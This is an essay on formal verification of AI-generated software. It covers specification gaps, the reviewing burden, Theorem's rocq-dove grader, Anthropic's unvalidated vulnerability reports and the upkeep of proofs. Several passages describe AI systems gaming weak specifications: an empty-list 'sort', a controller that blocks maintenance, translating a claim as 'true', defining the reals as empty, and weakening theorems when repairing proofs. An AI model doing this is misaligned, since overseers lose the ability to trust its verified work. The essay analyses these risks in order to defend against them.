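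Performance may suffer, because the program that is easiest to prove correct is often slow. Bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items, satisfies the same specification as merge sort, which splits the list and merges sorted halves. For a million numbers, bubble sort takes about 25,000 times as many comparisons. Similarly, in AlgoVeri some models left out the step that makes an algorithm fast. A specification can include a limit on running time, but then the proof has to cover that too.

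The choice of language has a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues attribute Dafny's high success rate largely to its unlimited whole numbers and automatic memory management, which remove many details from the proofs but make programs slower. Verus keeps those details because fast low-level code needs them. Fang and Xiong's interpreter represents memory as a list of addresses and their contents. This makes proofs easier, but a program may have to search the list, while an ordinary interpreter looks up an address directly.

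Building software for proof also doesn't help with software that already exists. Rewriting existing software can remove functions, as happened with the HACMS quadcopter. An AI system could rewrite a program with little effort and prove that the new version behaves like the old one, but that proof would still have to cover the old code's awkward features, so it is uncertain how much work this would save. Proofs written for existing code, like those for the 123 open-source libraries, can leave the programs unchanged unless the programs contain errors.

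This limitation should matter less as AI systems write a growing share of all code, since a utility can require new controllers to be written in a form that can be proved correct. But new code still calls old libraries, and each call needs a specification of what the library does.

Synthesis requires the most careful specification, because the computer may produce any design that satisfies it. Suppose the engineer specifies that if the maintenance crew flushes the main again and again, every tank must be full again and again. The crew can flush only while tank 1 is empty. A controller that always keeps some water in tank 1 prevents flushing, so the condition is false and the specification no longer requires the other tanks to be filled. A sensible engineer wouldn't design this, but a synthesis tool might, and so might a capable proposer with a reason to avoid filling the tanks. The engineer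 can rule it out by also requiring that the controller never block the crew, but only if someone thinks to add that requirement.

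## Reviewing specifications and keeping proofs up to date

Only someone who knew what the town wanted could have noticed the missing rule about the maintenance crew. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to read the statement to judge whether it is what they meant. Donaldson therefore thinks that reviewing and testing specifications matters more than ever now that AI systems write the proofs.

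### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

Suppose an engineer specifies only that the sorting function's output must be in ascending order. An AI system submits a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list. The proof takes one line, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The checker correctly accepts the proof, because the program meets the specification. The engineer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

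One way to find such gaps is to test the specification against programs known to be wrong. The table shows this test for three bad sorting programs. The first always returns an empty list, the second replaces every number with the smallest one, and the third drops repeated numbers.

| Required besides ascending order | Always returns an empty list | Turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1 | Turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 |
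|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Output is as long as the input | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Output and input contain the same values | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Every value occurs equally often in both | Fails | Fails | Fails |

DeepMind ran a test of this kind when it put two old bugs back into Signal's code. But such tests reveal only the gaps that the chosen wrong programs exploit.

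An overly strict specification is easier to discover than one that is too weak, which makes the proof easier and so produces no warning. If the engineer had required every number to be larger than the one before, no program could sort the list 1, 1, and every proof attempt would fail. The cause may still be unclear because, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, error messages often do not show whether the fault is in the code, the specification or the approach to the proof.

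Experts make these mistakes too. The same essay cites a 2024 paper that found 10 specification bugs in real libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Harmonic also found errors in a tenth of VERINA's specifications. Donaldson has found specifications harder to write than Hall's "Seven Myths" claims. That paper, a well-known defence of formal methods, holds that any practising engineer can learn the mathematics needed. Donaldson also suspects that AI assistance will leave fewer people with deep expertise and many more who know enough to be effective. This may be fine for writing proofs, which a machine checks, but it is worrying for reviewing definitions, because people without deep expertise can miss subtle flaws.

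Code can still fail even if it matches its specification perfectly. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* distinguishes failures in which the computer did not do what it should have done from failures in which people were wrong about what it should do. A proof rules out only the first kind. Metz adds that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

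### How much there is to read

Whether reviewing specifications takes more work as AI systems improve depends on how long the specifications are compared with the systems they describe, and on how many different specifications people need.

Compilers are a favourable case. To trust CompCert's theorem, a reviewer has to read its statement and the definitions of C and the target machine language, but none of the 32,000 lines of proof. These definitions are only part of the 4,000 lines that define CompCert's languages. The rest define intermediate languages, which the reviewer can skip because the proof deals with them. If the developers added ten more optimisation passes, the compiler and the proof would grow, but the reviewer would have nothing new to read.

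Similarly, in cryptography, the proof about Signal has about 250 lines for every line that people must trust. Some of the trusted lines describe the processor, so a proof about another library could reuse them.

Donaldson expects the same of the software that runs large language models for customers. He works on verifying it in Keystone, an ARIA-funded project of Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. A transformer computes its next token as a fixed mathematical function of its weights and the preceding tokens. Fast software adds many optimisations, such as storing intermediate results for opening text that several requests share, or letting new requests join a batch while others are still running. None of these should change the function, so one specification covers every optimised version.

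However, that function does not include time. A customer who gets an unusually quick answer might infer that somebody else recently sent the same opening, and a proof about tokens alone would not rule this out. Donaldson names leaks between customers and attacks that shut down the service as serious risks, so the project also needs some specifications beyond the function.

Reviewers have much more to read for a kernel. seL4's abstract specification has 4,900 lines for 8,700 lines of C. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* also cites a study of seL4's components in which specification size grew roughly in proportion to code size.

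Business software can be worse, because its specification can take about as long to read as the program. Suppose the waterworks wants a billing program. Households pay £1.20 per cubic metre for the first 100 cubic metres and £1.80 after that, pensioners get 10% off, and a household with a leak pays last year's average. The specification has to state every one of these rules, and the program is little more than the same rules in another notation. A proof would still catch slips such as a rounding error, but if whoever wrote the specification misunderstood the leak policy, the specification and the program would both contain the mistake.

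Existing business software adds another difficulty, because somebody must first work out what it is supposed to do. Many financial and government systems run on COBOL, which dates from 1959. According to the essay on cyber resilience, COBOL programs are notoriously hard to understand, and their original developers may have left long ago. The language also exists in many versions. Researchers who tried to define it mathematically in the 1990s acknowledged that they had covered only 40% of it.

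Plans that affect people may have no agreed specification. Suppose a drought leaves 600 litres of water for two houses, one with a single resident and one with five. Dividing the water equally between the houses gives the single resident 300 litres and the other five people 60 each, while dividing it equally between the people gives everyone 100. An AI system could write a rationing plan and prove that it follows either rule, but the town has to decide which rule is fair.

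The difference between these cases grows quickly with the volume of output. The table shows this for the invented proposer from the beginning, whose controllers double in length with each generation while the number it produces each month rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. The table assumes that a person needs an hour to read the specification of a first-generation controller and 20 hours to read a single specification that covers every controller.

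| What people have to read | Hours in generation 1 | Hours per month in generation 2 | Hours per month in generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specification for all controllers | 20, once | 0 | 0 |
| One per controller, always equally long | 10 per month | 100 | 1,000 |
| One per controller, growing with its length | 10 per month | 200 | 4,000 |

In the third generation, two reviewers with 300 hours a month between them could read 30% of the specifications if their length stayed the same, but only 7.5% if it grew. The hours in the first row stay at zero only while the outputs are of a familiar kind. If a more capable proposer also starts to design pumps, pipes and power supplies, each needs its own shared specification.

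### One generator for 1,276 specifications

Theorem tried to keep human effort flat for outputs that each need their own specification. When AI agents translated the textbook for its lf-lean project, people wrote no specification for any single statement. They built a program called rocq-dove, which works with the agents as follows:

1. It reads a statement in Rocq and generates a theorem that any valid translation has to satisfy.
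2. An agent writes the translation in Lean.
3. An existing tool converts the Lean version back into Rocq, so that both versions are in the same language.
4. The agent proves that they are equivalent.
5. A grader checks the proof, confirms that it proves the generated theorem and looks for additional assumptions.

If a reviewer needed ten minutes for each of 1,276 specifications, reviewing them all would take about 213 hours, or more than five working weeks. With a generator, people review one definition of a correct translation, however many statements there are.

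That definition has to be right, because a mistake in it would affect every translation. Theorem counts two statements as equivalent only if they match part by part and each can be converted into the other and back without losing anything. The conversion test alone works for data, but Theorem explains that it would make all true statements equivalent, so "1 = 1" would count as a translation of "2 = 2". An agent could then translate "my C++ compiler is correct" as "true" and prove that the translation was valid.

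Another loophole involved things that the source leaves undefined. If the source only assumes that the real numbers exist and have their usual properties, an agent could define the set of real numbers in Lean as empty, still assume those properties, and prove anything from the contradiction. The grader has an extra check against this.

Theorem's claimed 350-fold speed-up is based only on the 15 hours that people spent on the hardest statements, not the work of building rocq-dove. If building it had taken 500 hours, for example, the speed-up for this textbook would be about 10-fold. Later projects could reuse rocq-dove, though, and each one would raise the overall speed-up.

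Theorem expects the approach to work for other tasks where a program's new version must behave like the old one, such as making it faster or reorganising its code. It argues that, as programs grow, much of the work on new features is also of this kind. A textbook is an easy test of that argument, and Theorem notes that textbook problems are not real-world software engineering. The approach also depends on having a correct original. If the textbook contains a false definition, a faithful translation will contain it too, along with a proof that the two match. A new billing rule has no older version to match, so someone has to write the rule down and someone else should read it.

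Having agents flag about one percent of the code for human review, as DeepMind did for Signal, also saves a lot of reading, but the amount people must read still grows with the size of the program.

### Turning a request into a specification

People usually start with a sentence such as "don't let the tanks get too full before a storm", and an AI system can propose precise versions. "Too full" might mean above level 7 or above level 8, and it might apply to each tank or to the average. "Before" might mean an hour or a day. These three choices give eight possible specifications.

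The AI system could describe a situation in which the eight formulas give different results, such as one tank at level 9 and the others almost empty a few minutes before a storm, and ask the operator whether this is acceptable. If the operator says no, the limit applies to each tank. Two more questions would settle the other points. The operator would need to know the plant, but would not have to read the formulas or know logic.

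The weakness is that all eight versions can share a mistake. If none of them mentions pressure, asking about water levels won't reveal the omission. A model that writes both the specification and its tests may also misread the request the same way both times, which was a concern with the RISC-V interpreter. Donaldson warns that people should take special care before letting AI write both specifications and proofs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reports that researchers are already exploring how AI can help formalise what people want, but that people still need to know what they want.

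Existing material can supply some of this knowledge. Claude could derive its 239 specifications from fuzz tests because the libraries' developers had already decided what to test. This works less well for new software, which has no earlier tests to draw on.

### Bug reports that people have to confirm

AI systems also report software faults without proving them, which leaves people with a lot of work when no checker can verify the reports. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives security researchers access to its most advanced models to find and fix vulnerabilities. On 8 October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), Anthropic said that it had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". By 2 November, its dashboard showed 37,966 candidates.

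Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, went through the 7,349 findings in Anthropic's public register. Of these, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. That left 5,276, of which 217 had a public fix. Since Garrity's previous count in September, the register had gained 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program cURL, received 45 of the reports. He analysed 34, found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, and confirmed six as minor ones. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are genuine. Stenberg's sample does not refute that figure, because it covers one project and cURL may be unusually well tested, but it does show that maintainers can't assume a report is right. The low number of fixes is harder to interpret, because a confirmed fault may also go unfixed until a volunteer has time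 for it.

Christiano's argument that people can rely on AI-generated work depends partly on a particular security hole being easy to confirm. Even if each hole is easy to confirm, checking 29,000 candidates at half an hour each would take 14,500 hours, or about seven person-years. Anthropic has responded by letting maintainers scan their own software and sort the findings themselves. It has also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything. Garrity objects that this passes the work on to the people the project promised to help.

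Claude's proofs that programs do not crash needed no such sorting, because Rocq checked every one of them. But nearly everyone agrees that a program should not crash, while whether some unusual behaviour counts as a vulnerability can depend on how people use the program and what its developers intended. A proof cannot settle that until someone has written the intention into a specification.

### When the system changes

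In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that program verification would fail because programs constantly change. According to Donaldson, they described production software as a mass of patches and improvised repairs, and saw "no reason to believe that verifying a modified program is any easier" than starting from scratch. They thought a researcher might spend years on a proof, only for the program to change.

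seL4 partly supports them. When its developers added reply capabilities, which let a program answer another program that has called it, updating the proofs took about a person-year. This is much less than the 11 person-years for the two original refinement proofs, so verifying the modified kernel was easier. But if the developers had added one such feature every month, they would have needed 12 person-years of proof work each year, more than the original proofs took. Members of the project also report that the interfaces between parts of the proof are "rarely small or stable", so a change in one part can spread to others.

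The human work a change requires depends on what changed. If the proposer rewrites the rule for tank 3 and the specification stays the same, an AI system can look for a new proof, and the checker confirms it. If the town fits slower valves, somebody also has to correct the world model and have the correction reviewed. If the town decides that the last tank must always keep four units for the fire brigade, the specification itself changes, and the reviewers have to consider how the new rule fits with the old ones, since water kept for the fire brigade leaves less room for storm water.

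It is also unclear who should do this work for software that many people share. The essay on cyber resilience points out that all users of an open-source library benefit when it is verified, while its maintainers bear most of the cost. Once the library is verified, every new feature needs a proof, and many developers would struggle to modify verified code that others wrote.

### Proofs that break for no good reason

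Sometimes a proof fails although nothing important has changed. In Dafny and similar tools, an automatic solver searches for the proof again each time it checks the program. Many of the facts it can use are general, such as "if a tank's valve is open, one unit flows out", and the solver chooses which tanks to apply them to by looking for certain patterns in the formulas. With twenty tanks, a fact about any three of them has 8,000 instances, and the proof may need only one. Renaming a variable or swapping two lines can change the order in which the solver tries the instances, so that it runs out of time before reaching the right one.

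Donaldson reports that at AWS, a heavy user of Dafny that has also helped develop it, verified code sometimes stops verifying after small, seemingly unrelated edits. AWS says this instability is one reason Dafny has not spread further, and has published advice on structuring code to reduce it. The delays its engineers reported for their authorisation software are to be expected as a project grows. Suppose each proof has a one in 1,000 chance of failing after an edit, independently of the others. About 10% of edits would then break at least one proof in a project with 100 proofs, compared with 63% in a project with 1,000 and more than 99% in a project with 5,000.

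A program is no less safe when its proof breaks in this way, but a strict gatekeeper would have to reject the new version until someone repairs the proof. Proofs in Rocq or Lean are less vulnerable because they usually record the steps, so no solver has to find them again.

### Repairing proofs with AI

Donaldson considers such repairs ideal work for AI. An agent could watch for proofs that stop working, then adjust solver settings, patterns and invariants until they work again. He also sees growing evidence that language models are good at repairing proofs after real changes to the code. If they can keep proofs up to date with the code almost automatically, he writes, the argument of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis would be much weaker.

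The recent projects fit this view. Claude repaired proofs for Sergey's verification of the Move compiler component, and coding agents adapted CompCert's finished proof to Lean in six weeks. But both projects lasted only weeks, and a utility needs to know whether agents can keep a proof up to date through years of changes, including design changes. Proofcraft needed more than two years to extend seL4's security proofs to 64-bit Arm processors, although people did most of that work.

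AI systems could also discard the old proof and write a new one. Verifying a modified program would then be as much work as verifying the original, as the critics of 1979 expected, but this would matter little if AI could write new proofs quickly. Today's largest proofs still take too long for this. The Signal verification took four weeks, so a team that wrote a new proof for each version at that pace could release at most 13 versions a year. Reusing parts of the old proof would presumably take much less time.

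An agent told to repair a broken proof could make it pass by weakening the theorem or adding an assumption, and after enough small repairs the theorem might no longer match what its reviewers approved. Operators can prevent this by storing the specification where agents cannot edit it and comparing every new proof with that copy. Theorem's grader makes this comparison for each attempt. Agents could then repair proofs every night without supervision, and people would only have to read proposed changes to the specification and the world model.
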